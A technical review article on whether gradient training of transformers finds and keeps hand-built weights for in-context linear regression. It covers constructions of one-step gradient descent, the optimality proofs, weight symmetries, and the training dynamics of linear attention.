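# Whether training finds and keeps hand-built transformer weights for regression

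## What does it mean for training to find a hand-built regression algorithm?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates each one using information from the others. Large language models are transformers, and one of their best-known abilities is in-context learning. After reading a few worked examples in the prompt, they can handle a new case of the same kind without any change to their weights. It is hard to see how this works in real language, so many researchers study it with linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its counterpart in more dimensions) to data.

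Some papers use a construction, meaning weights chosen by hand so that the network provably carries out a known regression algorithm on the examples in its prompt. Others train a network from random weights on many regression problems and examine the trained solution. A construction proves that a transformer can implement the algorithm. Whether training would find those weights and whether it would keep them are separate questions, though the literature often conflates them.

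### The task

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gave in-context linear regression its usual form. Each prompt contains (x, y) pairs, computed from a new random linear function at random inputs, followed by one more x, called the query. The network must predict the query's y-value. Because the function changes from prompt to prompt, memorising one function doesn't help, and the network has to work out the current one from the pairs.

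Take a prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the query 3, and suppose that y = wx plus a little noise. Three standard methods give three answers:

- Least squares picks the w with the smallest total squared error. Here that is (1·2 + 2·3) / (1² + 2²) = 8/5 = 1.6, so the prediction is 4.8.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty λw² on large coefficients. With λ = 1 the denominator rises from 5 to 6, w falls to 1.33 and the prediction to 4. When the coefficients and the noise are Gaussian, ridge with the right λ is the best possible predictor.
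- Gradient descent starts from a guess, say w = 0, and repeatedly moves w a little way down the slope of the error. With the error averaged over the pairs and halved, and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.4 and the second 0.7. Later steps creep towards 1.6.

In more dimensions, with the inputs as the rows of a matrix X, the least-squares solution is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy and the ridge solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. The task is attractive because these solutions are known. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says they make it possible to ask precisely which algorithm a trained transformer emulates.

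### Outer training and inner algorithm

Gradient descent can occur at two levels here. Outer training changes the network's weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) generated a batch of new regression problems at every step, measured the squared error at the queries, and used Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, to adjust the weights. The inner algorithm is whatever the trained network computes when a prompt passes through its layers once. If a network ran gradient descent on the small prompt above, the value w = 0.4 would exist only in its activations during that pass, and the same weights would produce another value for the next prompt.

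Outer training produces good predictors. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on functions of 20 variables for 500,000 steps. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples, where least squares reaches zero, and 0.0006 after 40. Memorisation could not explain this, because even the best of the 32 million coefficient vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2. So the network computes something much like regression, but we can't tell from the error curve how it does so.

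### What the layers can compute

An attention layer multiplies each token by weight matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query vector is different from the query at the end of the prompt. The layer scores each pair of tokens by the inner product of one token's query vector with the other's key vector, then updates every token with a sum of value vectors weighted by those scores. Before using the scores as weights, standard attention passes them through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one.

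Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out. With tokens eᵢ, the update of token j is then

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P W_V (Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ) W_Kᵀ W_Q eⱼ,

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the query, key and value matrices and P is an output projection. Everything in this formula is a sum of products. If each token holds one pair (x, y), the bracket contains Σxy and Σx², which were 8 and 5 in the example. That is nearly all a gradient step needs, and von Oswald and colleagues could set the matrices by hand so that one layer takes exactly one step.

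Least squares also has to divide 8 by 5, and no polynomial can do this division exactly for every prompt. Layer normalisation can help because it subtracts the mean from a token's entries and divides them by their standard deviation. A construction can therefore divide by a number it needs by setting the standard deviation to that number. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) used division in this way as a building block in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*.

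### Existing, reached, kept

The weakest of the three claims is that suitable weights exist. It concerns only the architecture, and constructing such weights proves it. Akyürek and colleagues proved, for instance, that a fixed number of layers can carry out a gradient step, with a hidden size that grows in proportion to the number of variables. They added that their bounds describe what suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

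A second claim is that training reaches the weights. This depends on the optimiser and the starting weights as well as the architecture, because the training loss is not convex and can have flat stretches and poor stopping points. From here on, a solution is reachable if a stated optimiser finds it with a stated frequency from a stated distribution of starting weights. A solution can exist without being reachable. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) studied a gated convolutional network which, like linear attention, computes only polynomials. The network can express gradient descent with a squared error of about 10⁻¹³, but standard training stopped near 10⁻⁵.

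The third claim is that training keeps the weights. A solution is stable if training that starts at or near it stays near it, or near weights that compute the same function. A valid construction can be unstable. The inner step size of 0.1 in the example would be stored in the network's weights, and if a step size of 0.2 gave better predictions on average over the training prompts, outer training would move the weights away from 0.1. The optimiser can move away from even a true minimum if the loss curves too sharply there for the outer step size.

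Researchers published constructions faster than they produced evidence about training. Akyürek and colleagues published theirs in November 2022. Von Oswald and colleagues published a simpler one within weeks, and remarked that it was unclear whether optimisation finds weights that coincide with the earlier construction. In June 2023 Ahn, Cheng and colleagues took up the question of training in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, where they analysed the training loss itself. That October, in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that the hand-built weights had come with no method for reaching them by training. They were mainly criticising the extension of results from small regression models to language models, but the objection applies to regression too. In July 2026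 Hagiwara wrote, in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, that it was still unclear whether training had produced the published implementations.

### Three strengths of match

Suppose that training has finished and someone wants to know whether the result "is" the construction. That can mean three things of increasing strength.

Two predictors match functionally when they make the same predictions. Akyürek and colleagues measured this with the average squared difference between two predictors over many random prompts, which doesn't depend on how either predictor reached its answer. The comparison needs many prompts because different algorithms can agree on a single one. On the small prompt above, one gradient step of size 0.4 gives exactly 1.6, the least-squares answer. But on the prompt (1, 2), (3, 3), the same step gives w = 2.2, while least squares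 gives 1.1. Including prompts unlike those used in training makes the comparison even harder to pass by luck.

A trained network matches a construction mechanistically if it performs the same internal computation. Hagiwara built a small two-layer transformer that computes the least-squares line using layer normalisation, then trained the same architecture ten times. If a trained network used the constructed mechanism, the reciprocal of the standard deviation inside its second normalisation should track the reciprocal of the variance of the prompt's x-values. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs. The run with the lowest test error had a correlation of only 0.51, so it appears to have produced least-squares answers by a different computation. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a transformer with masked linear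 self-attention, where the network's output agrees with the construction's but the network does not use its internal cells as the construction does.

A low correlation is evidence against this particular use of layer normalisation, but even a high one leaves the rest of the network untested. A stronger test is to remove or alter the suspected part and see how the predictions change. Two networks can also be compared without a full explanation of either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether they share an interpretation.

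A weight match is the strongest of the three. It means the same weights up to equivalence, and that qualification matters a great deal. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers from different random seeds to predict a simple random process with four states. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, and in each a three-dimensional part of the hidden state carried the same dynamics. But when their weights were compared directly, the cosine similarity was near zero, about the same as for unrelated vectors.

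### Why weights match only up to equivalence

A toy network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a·b·x, where the right answer is x. It is correct whenever a·b = 1, as with (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). These pairs are equivalent weights, meaning different settings that compute the same function. Plain distance between weights is misleading here, because (10, 0.1) is about 9 units from (1, 1) but computes the same function, while (1.1, 1.1) is only 0.14 units away and is wrong by 21 per cent. Comparing the products a·b avoids this problem.

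Matrices can be changed in more ways without affecting the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general form for two linear layers, in which replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix g. The query and key matrices of an attention layer can be changed in the same way, since the scores depend only on their product. For grouped-query attention, a common variant, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that such changes of basis in the query–key and value–output pairs account for all the equivalent weights if the matrices have full rank and the heads are distinct.

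Because linear self-attention has no softmax between the scores and the values, we can also divide the key–query product by some factor and multiply the value–projection product by the same factor without changing the output. The optimum that Ahn and colleagues derived for a single layer therefore holds only up to this rescaling. Von Oswald and colleagues removed the ambiguity before making comparisons by dividing the trained key–query product by the mean of its diagonal and multiplying the other product by the same number. This simple correction usually failed for deeper networks with separate weights in each layer, so a failed weight match may mean that nobody has yet found the right correction.

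Because different weights can compute the same function, counting zeros also cannot rule out the hand-built construction. Shen and colleagues pointed out that its key and query matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros at the size of the language model LLaMA, whose real matrices are far denser. But a change of basis makes half the entries in the hand-built matrices non-zero without changing the function the layer computes. Shen and colleagues' other objections do not depend on the number of zeros.

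The choice among equivalent weights can still affect training because it changes the gradients. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied query weights by a factor c and divided key weights by it. No output changed, but the query gradients shrank by that factor and the key gradients grew by it. In the two-weight example, the slope with respect to b near (10, 0.1) is about a hundred times the slope with respect to a, while near (1, 1) the two are equal. Training can therefore change two sets of weights quite differently even if they compute the same function, so a result about the stability of one set may not hold for the other.

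### What a test of reachability has to state

Tan and Zhao (2026), in *Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer*, set out to learn whether their least-squares weights are "a reachable and stable endpoint" of ordinary training, and concluded that they are. Hagiwara's ten runs address a similar question about a different construction. The two tests have little in common:

| | Tied-weight test (April 2026) | Ten-run test (July 2026) |
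|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One linear layer, with a single free number L | Two layers of two heads, width 4, with layer normalisation; the weights are free |
| Data | 500 points on one line, y = 2x, with slight noise | 5,000 prompts of 50 pairs, with a new line for each |
| Target | The y-values of those points | The least-squares prediction at the query |
| Optimiser | Adam, 5,000 epochs | Step size 0.005, up to 20,000 epochs, with a penalty on input and output weights |
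| Starting weights | L = 0.5 | A different initialisation in each run |
| Runs | One trajectory | Ten |

In the tied-weight test, L moved to its theoretical value, but the construction's formulas fixed everything else, including the output weight, which Tan and Zhao computed from the data. This shows that an optimiser can tune the last number of a solution when the rest is already in place, but it doesn't show that a network with free weights would find the whole solution. Training did not require in-context learning, because there was only one line to fit. One trajectory that settles down is also weak evidence of stability when the weights can move along only one direction.

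Hagiwara's test comes much closer to showing whether training can reach the construction, but its details limit the answer. The model is trained on the least-squares prediction, which is a more direct signal than a raw y-value would be. The penalty favours compact weights like those of the construction, though Hagiwara reports similar results without it. The success rate is also uncertain because there were only ten runs. If "reached" means a correlation above 0.9, two runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

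## Does training a single linear attention layer find one step of gradient descent?

Training a single linear attention layer on in-context linear regression does find one step of gradient descent, under standard assumptions. Researchers have recovered the hand-built weights, up to equivalence, by training such a layer, and have proved that training reaches them from a restricted set of starting weights. But one step of gradient descent is a weak regression method, and training finds it because the layer can do nothing better. Modest changes to the data or architecture change which algorithm training finds.

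### The construction, step by step

Von Oswald and colleagues put each example into one token, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). Their layer has to take one gradient step on the prompt's squared loss,

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

starting from some guess w₀. With step size η, gradient descent changes the guess by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The layer's weights are the same for every prompt, so they cannot hold the new coefficients w₀ + Δw. The layer can instead take the gradient step by subtracting Δw·xᵢ from each target yᵢ in the tokens. The old coefficients w₀ make the same errors on these altered targets as the new coefficients make on the original ones.

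The weights that do this are as follows, with a semicolon between the rows of a matrix and I for the identity matrix:

W_K = W_Q = [ I  0 ; 0  0 ]

W_V = [ 0  0 ; w₀ᵀ  −1 ]

P = (η/N) I

1. The key and query matrices delete the y-entry of each token. The score between example i and token j is then the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ.
2. The value matrix turns example i into (0, w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ), which is the error of the starting guess on that example.
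3. The layer adds up these errors, weighted by the scores, and P multiplies the sum by η/N.

The last entry of token j therefore becomes

yⱼ + (η/N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ,

which is the altered target. The query token starts as (x_q, −w₀·x_q) and does not count as an example in the sum. Its last entry becomes −(w₀ + Δw)·x_q, and flipping the sign gives the prediction after one gradient step.

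The earlier prompt has the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the query 3. With w₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, η/N is 0.05. The query's last entry starts at 0. The layer adds 0.05 × [(−2)(1·3) + (−3)(2·3)] = −1.2 to it, and flipping the sign gives a prediction of 1.2. Gradient descent's first step on this prompt gave w = 0.4, which leads to the same prediction, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The layer also changes the y-values of the two examples from 2 and 3 to 1.6 and 2.2, which is what remains after subtracting the predictions for w = 0.4, so a second copy of the layer would take the second step.

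### The one-layer experiment

To see whether training finds these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer on problems with 10 input dimensions and 10 examples. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the coefficients from a standard Gaussian, and added no noise. They trained the key, query, value and projection matrices from very small random values, using Adam with 2,048 new problems at every step. The published comparison covers five random seeds.

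They compared the trained layer to the construction with w₀ = 0. The construction's only free parameter is the step size η, which they set by searching for the value with the lowest average error over 10,000 problems.

They first compared the two layers on 10,000 further problems. The predictions almost coincided, and so did the sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query input. The layer's prediction is linear in the query input, so its sensitivity is the whole coefficient vector that the layer has fitted to the prompt. Comparing these vectors is a more demanding test than comparing single predictions.

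After the rescaling described in the previous section, the trained matrix products also looked the same as the constructed ones. Von Oswald and colleagues then averaged the trained and constructed products entry by entry, and the averaged layer had the same loss as the two original layers. If the two layers had computed the same function with different weights, averaging would usually have raised the loss. In the toy network with output a·b·x, the settings (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both multiply x by 1, but their average, (5.05, 5.05), multiplies it by 25.5.

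Changing the data after training gave further evidence. When the researchers widened the range of the inputs or enlarged the coefficients, the trained layer and the construction lost accuracy together. Larger inputs make the prompt's loss steeper, so a step tuned for inputs between −1 and 1 overshoots. Least squares does not have this weakness, so a layer that had learned it would not have failed this way. The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both it and the construction diverged, but when every update was damped by a factor of 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 rounds.

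The match depends on how many different problems the layer is trained on. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by cycling through a fixed set of problems instead of drawing new ones. Layers trained on very small sets did not align with gradient descent, but those trained on more than 2,048 problems aligned almost perfectly. With some random seeds, the loss plateaued for a long time before falling.

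The trained layer matches the hand-built one in function, mechanism and weights. Mechanism and weights are nearly the same thing in a layer this simple, because the two matrix products are the whole mechanism. The main weakness in the evidence is the small number of runs. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 per cent, so the case that training can reach these weights depends heavily on theory.

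### How good is the best single step?

The theory is easiest to follow when the inputs xᵢ and the true coefficients w are both standard Gaussian in d dimensions and there is no noise, because this case can be worked by hand. One gradient descent step of size η from zero gives the coefficients ηSw, where S = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the empirical covariance of the prompt's N inputs. The expected squared error at the query is then the average of ‖w − ηSw‖².

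On average S is the identity matrix. But S varies from prompt to prompt, and this makes the average of S² larger than the identity, by a factor of 1 + (d+1)/N. Multiplying out the square gives

error(η) = d [1 − 2η + η²(1 + (d+1)/N)].

The minimum lies at

η* = 1 / (1 + (d+1)/N),

and the error there is d(1 − η*), or d(d+1)/(N+d+1).

With d = 10 and N = 10, the best step size is 1/2.1, about 0.476, which leaves an error of about 5.24. Always predicting zero gives an error of 10, so the best step removes less than half of that error. A step size of 1, which would be optimal if the prompt had infinitely many examples, gives an error of 11, which is worse than always predicting zero. Least squares has no error because ten noiseless examples determine the ten coefficients.

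| Examples in the prompt (d = 10) | Best step | Error of the best step | Error of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.476 | 5.24 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.645 | 3.55 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.11 | 0 |

The difference between taking one step of gradient descent and solving the regression problem hardly matters with a thousand examples but is large with ten. Von Oswald and colleagues used ten examples in ten dimensions, so in their setting, saying that the trained layer does gradient descent is quite different from saying that it solves the regression problem.

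### Why no other weights do better

The calculation above compares only step sizes. A layer for ten-dimensional inputs has two 11-by-11 matrix products, and other values for their entries might do better than one gradient step of any size.

Ahn and colleagues proved that none does, for Gaussian inputs without noise. In the standard Gaussian case, their global minimum has exactly the step size η*. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that, even with noise in the y-values, every global minimum makes the predictions of one gradient step, so no unrelated solution has an equally low loss. Noise slightly reduces the best step size. In the example, noise with a variance of 1 lowers it from 0.476 to 0.455.

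Mahankali and colleagues also explain in their proof where the gradient step comes from. They rewrite the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the coefficient vector that the layer implicitly fits to the prompt and the best possible one, the ridge solution. The layer cannot make this distance zero, because the ridge solution needs a matrix inverse and the layer's coefficients are only polynomials in the data.

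They then show that replacing the ridge solution with ηXᵀy in this expression leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged, whatever the weights. This holds because rotating all the Gaussian inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, and negating all the y-values in a prompt gives an equally likely prompt. After averaging over prompts, the only part of the ridge solution that can influence the layer's weights is therefore a multiple of Xᵀy. The layer can produce ηXᵀy exactly, which is the result of one gradient step from zero, up to the 1/N in the definition of the step.

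The argument hardly uses the fact that y is a linear function of x, so Mahankali and colleagues could extend it to nonlinear functions whose distribution has the same two symmetries, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, though perhaps with a different step size. A layer this restricted ends up at a gradient step for a wide range of targets, so the result reflects the architecture and the inputs more than the task. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about learning to optimise.

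The inputs matter a good deal. If they vary more in some directions than in others, a single step size suits none of them well, and the optimum becomes preconditioned gradient descent: the layer multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix that gives each direction its own step. For inputs with variances λ₁, …, λ_d along their principal directions, and standard Gaussian coefficients, Ahn and colleagues derived the step in direction i as

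1 / [(1 + 1/N) λᵢ + (1/N) Σₖ λₖ].

With ten examples and two directions whose variances are 4 and 1, the steps are 0.204 and 0.625. With a thousand examples they rise to 0.249 and 0.994, close to the inverse variances 0.25 and 1. The second term in the denominator acts like a ridge penalty, since it shrinks every step and matters most when there are few examples. The same layer can express both plain and preconditioned steps, because the preconditioner replaces the identity block in the key–query product.

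### From the starting weights to the minimum

None of this shows that training reaches the minimum, because the loss is not convex and an optimiser could stop elsewhere. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges from suitable starting weights to the global minimum that Ahn and colleagues described. The proof treats the key–query product and the projection–value product each as a single trainable matrix and uses the exact average loss over all possible prompts.

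The starting weights have to take the form

W_KQ = σ [ A  0 ; 0  0 ],  W_PV = σ [ 0  0 ; 0  1 ],

where A is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues and with norm 1, and σ is a small positive number. A may be random. One recipe fills a matrix M with independent random entries and divides MMᵀ by its norm. In the worked example, σ must be below about 0.55.

These conditions make the proof possible:

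- The blocks that start at zero stay at zero. The flow then involves only one matrix U, which grows out of σA, and one number v, which starts at σ. Predictions depend on their product vU.
- U and v start with equal norms, and gradient flow keeps the norms equal. This balance settles which of the equivalent weights training ends at. In the worked example v goes to about 1.23 and U to 0.388 times the identity, with a product of 0.476.
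- The bound on σ puts the starting loss below the loss of a layer whose weights are all zero. The gradient vanishes at that all-zero point too, but gradient flow never raises the loss, so it cannot end there.

Zhang and colleagues then prove that the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum (a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality). The gradient is therefore non-zero wherever the loss is above its minimum, so the flow continues down to the global minimum.

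In ten dimensions, 121 entries of the two products affect the prediction. The assumption fixes 20 of them at zero, their value in the solution, and leaves a 10 by 10 block and one other number to learn. That is far more to learn than the single number in Tan and Zhao's tied-weight test, but part of the solution is still built into the start. Zhang and colleagues left other random starts to future work.

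Von Oswald and colleagues' experiment covers much of what the theorem leaves out. All their weights started at random, the four matrices were separate, and Adam took finite steps on finite batches. The theorem shows that gradient flow succeeds with probability one from the distribution of starting weights it assumes, a success rate that the experiment's five seeds could not establish. Together they make a strong case that training can reach one gradient step in this layer, but neither proves that an ordinary optimiser will do so from ordinary random weights.

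The converged layer's step size is part of its weights, so it remains tuned to the number of examples in the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that the error of a layer trained on prompts of length N and tested on prompts of length M shrinks roughly like 1/M + 1/N². In the worked example, their formula splits the error of 5.24 into 2.49 from the short test prompt and 2.74 from the short training prompts. With an endless test prompt, the first part would vanish, but the second would remain because the layer would still multiply the correct answer by 0.476.

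### Inputs whose spread changes between prompts

A fixed preconditioner works only if the inputs have the same covariance as in training. Doubling all the inputs in a long prompt makes the layer's predictions four times too large, because its step contains the square of the inputs. One could try to fix this by training on prompts with many different covariances.

Zhang and colleagues tested that idea mathematically. They drew new variances for every prompt and again proved that training converges to a global minimum from the same kind of starting weights, with a different bound on σ. But the layer predicts poorly at that minimum. When the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are very long, its average prediction is only a third of the correct value.

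A single input direction shows why. If the inputs in a long prompt have variance λ and the layer's step size is c, the layer recovers cλ times the true coefficient. Exact recovery requires c = 1/λ, but c is a fixed weight and λ changes between prompts. The best fixed value is the average of λ² divided by the average of λ³, which here is 2/6 = 1/3. The layer then recovers the true coefficient when λ = 3, a third of it when λ = 1 and twice it when λ = 6. A third of the original average squared error remains however long the prompts are. Least squares would be exact because it divides by the variance measured in each prompt.

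More varied training therefore does not bring this layer closer to least squares. The limit is in what the layer can express, so a better optimiser would reach the same compromise. Zhang and colleagues found that larger nonlinear transformers handled changing covariances better, but they also fell short of least squares when the inputs were largest.

### Coefficients with a non-zero average

So far the coefficients have averaged zero across prompts, so w₀ = 0 is the natural starting guess. If they instead scatter around a nonzero vector w*, the prior mean, a good learner would start at w* and use the prompt to correct that guess.

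The standard layer can't do this. Its answer starts from the zero in the query token, and every term it adds is a product with sums over the examples, so it can't add the fixed term w*·x_q. The original construction allows a non-zero w₀, but only if the query token already contains −w₀·x_q.

Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*. The "initialization" in the title is the initial guess for the query's y-value, not the weights from which training starts, so the paper is not evidence that a different random seed would lead to a different algorithm.

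Xie and colleagues trained layers on problems with 10 dimensions and 10 examples, using 5,000 Adam steps. With the guess fixed at zero and a non-zero prior mean, the loss stayed above that of one gradient step taken from w*, and the gap grew in proportion to the squared length of w*. Adding attention heads helped up to 11 heads, one more than the number of dimensions. More heads than that made almost no difference, and the researchers proved that the extra heads cannot enlarge the set of functions the layer can express.

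The gap closed when Xie and colleagues made the guess trainable. They wrote w·x_q into the query token and trained w with Adam as an extra vector. A single head then matched one gradient step from w* in its loss, predictions and sensitivities. The theory is weaker than in the zero-mean case because they proved only that the gradient vanishes at the intended solution for infinitely long prompts, and they conjecture that this solution is the global minimum.

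Another of their theorems cannot be right as stated. According to it, when prompts are infinitely long and the prior mean is non-zero, the ordinary layer has no non-trivial weights at which the gradient vanishes. But as a prompt grows, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches that prompt's own coefficients, whatever their prior mean. In the limit, one step of size 1 from zero makes no error, so the gradient of the squared error vanishes at the weights that implement this step. Starting at zero is a disadvantage for finite prompts, but the disadvantage disappears as they get longer.

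*In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) had already given a lower bound on this disadvantage. In the worked example, the bound is about 0.083 times the squared length of w*. If every coefficient has a mean of 1, the best single-head layer's error is at least 0.83 higher than the 5.24 left by a step from w*. The difference is at most 5.24, because a plain step from zero would leave an error of 10.48.

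Zhang, Wu and Bartlett fixed this by adding a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small feed-forward network that ordinary transformers apply to each token after attention. Theirs was linear, so it amounts to one more matrix multiplication. If the last row of that matrix is (w*ᵀ, 1), the MLP adds w*·x_q to the query's answer, and the attention weights can supply the correction. They proved that the best such block computes one preconditioned gradient step from w*, and that no other function the block can compute does equally well.

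Xie and colleagues object that this block does not restore plain gradient descent, because it takes a Newton step, in which the preconditioner approximates the inverse covariance. In their own experiments, though, the inputs have identity covariance, so the optimal preconditioner is a single step size and the two descriptions agree.

How training uses the extra matrix is less certain. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett proved that gradient flow converges when it trains the starting guess and the preconditioner directly. In that setting the model is already one-step gradient descent, and training only tunes it. They left open whether training the block's actual matrices would reach the same result.

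They also trained small GPT-2 models with and without MLPs. These models have several layers and nonlinearities. Each problem had 20 dimensions and 40 examples. When the coefficients averaged zero, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without. When every coefficient averaged 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without. So MLPs help trained models use a shared mean, but these losses cannot show whether the models store it as the starting point of a gradient step.

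### A prompt that includes the mean of the inputs

A different problem arises when each prompt's inputs have their own non-zero mean μ. In a long prompt, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ then approaches the covariance plus μμᵀ. Because μμᵀ changes from prompt to prompt, no fixed preconditioner can undo it.

Huang and Ge (2025), in *Task Descriptors Help Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, gave the layer a task descriptor, which is information about the task supplied alongside the examples. The descriptor was the mean of the inputs, μ, and they copied it into every token to form (μ, xᵢ, yᵢ). For very long prompts, the best layer subtracts μ from each xᵢ before multiplying by yᵢ.

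In one dimension, with μ = 3, a variance of 1 and y = 2x, the average of x·y approaches 2 × (1 + 9) = 20. With the mean subtracted, the average of (x − 3)·y approaches 2 × (10 − 9) = 2, the correct coefficient. The subtraction means the layer no longer takes a plain gradient step on the prompt's squared loss, because the gradient of that loss at zero contains x rather than x − μ. Training produces a different algorithm in the same kind of layer because the tokens hold different information.

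Huang and Ge proved that gradient flow reaches this solution, again from small, balanced starting weights with most blocks at zero. Here there is also a new family of equivalent weights. Adding any matrix U with Uᵀ = −U to the block of the key–query product that multiplies μ on both sides leaves the output unchanged, because μᵀUμ is always zero. Their starting weights are symmetric and gradient flow keeps them symmetric, which selects one member of the family.

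For shorter prompts, the measured mean and covariance differ from the true ones, and the best layer uses two more blocks of the key–query product to reduce the resulting error. Huang and Ge trained layers with Adam on five-dimensional problems and found the predicted pattern of four blocks, each a multiple of the identity. As they raised the number of examples from 100 to 600, the two extra blocks shrank and the other two stayed near −1 and 1 after scaling, as the theory predicts.

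The benefit depends on how the descriptor appears in the prompt. When Huang and Ge placed μ in a single token at the start, a one-layer network did about as well as one with no descriptor. Only deeper networks benefited from it in this form.

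## What route does training take to that solution, and what changes the route?

The route depends on how the layer stores its key and query weights. If a single matrix holds their product, the training loss stays flat for a while and then drops once. If the key and query matrices are separate, as in real transformers, the loss can fall in a series of steps, and at each step the layer starts to use one more direction of the inputs. Both routes lead to the same function, the one-layer minimum described above. In this model, the choice of optimiser affects the order and speed of learning but, as far as theory shows, not the final function. The minimum can move if the training data changes.

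### Two factors or three

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, worked out both routes for layers with several attention heads, whose outputs the layer adds together. Let β be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the prompt. The two versions of the layer then predict

merged: Σₕ vₕ βᵀUₕx_q

separate: Σₕ vₕ (βᵀkₕ)(qₕᵀx_q)

Here vₕ is a single number from head h's value matrix, Uₕ is its merged key–query matrix, and kₕ and qₕ are its key and query vectors. All other relevant weights start at zero and stay there, as in Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's convergence theorem. Each head in the separate version responds to only one direction of the query, so the layer needs at least as many heads as input dimensions. With that many heads, the two versions can express the same functions.

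They train differently because the merged version multiplies two trainable factors and the separate version multiplies three. A toy case shows how much this matters. Suppose that the factors are all equal to u, that they start at 0.01, and that their product should reach 1. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, each factor grows at a rate equal to the remaining error times the product of the other factors:

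- With two factors, du/dt = u(1 − u²). While u is small this is nearly du/dt = u, which is exponential growth, and going from 0.01 to 1 takes a time of about ln(100) = 4.6.
- With three factors, du/dt = u²(1 − u³). While u is small this is nearly du/dt = u², and the same growth takes 1/0.01 − 1/1 = 99, or about 100.

In the full equations, the product passes one half at almost exactly these times, and it climbs from 10 to 90 per cent of its target in about 2 units of time in both cases. With three factors, the loss curve therefore stays nearly flat for almost 100 units and then drops in about 2. Starting at 0.001 instead raises the wait to only 6.9 units with two factors, but to about 1,000 with three.

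For the attention layer, Zhang, Singh and colleagues derived that the loss stays on a plateau for a time proportional to ln(1/start) with merged weights and to 1/(λ² × start) with separate ones, where start is the size of the starting weights and λ is the variance of the inputs along the direction being learned. In their experiments, larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and the largest removed them, so the loss decayed smoothly. Many practical initialisations lie between these extremes.

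*Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes a similar effect in another attention model. Two of the model's weight matrices grow together within a time of order ln(1/s), where s is the starting size of the weights. Meanwhile, the query and key weights stay near their starting size because the leading term of their gradient vanishes at zero.

### One drop with merged weights

With merged weights, the gradient is zero at only two functions: the one that always predicts zero and the one that minimizes the loss. Training that starts from small weights stays near the first for a while, then moves to the second.

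Zhang, Singh and colleagues solved the whole training path exactly for inputs that vary equally in all directions. In this case, the layer computes one gradient step throughout training, and only the step size changes, rising along an S-shaped curve. In the earlier example with ten dimensions and ten examples, it rises from near zero to 0.476. If training stopped at half that step size, the error would be 6.43 instead of 5.24, but the layer would still match gradient descent with a smaller step.

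When the input variances are unequal, the merged matrix has to rotate as well as grow, but the loss still drops only once. Early in training, the matrix is roughly a multiple of the squared input covariance, so a direction with variance 0.4 gets a step 16 times larger than one with variance 0.1. At the minimum, where training ends, the lower-variance direction gets the larger step.

### A staircase with separate weights

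In the separate version, training can stall near many more points. For every subset of the inputs' principal directions (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix), there is a function that uses the subset as well as possible and ignores the rest, and the gradient is zero there. Four dimensions give 2⁴ = 16 such functions. All but the full solution are saddle points, so training will eventually move past them.

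From small weights, training visits only five of the sixteen. It adds the directions one at a time, starting with the one in which the inputs vary most:

1. Near zero, a head's key and query vectors grow fastest along the strongest direction that the layer does not yet use.
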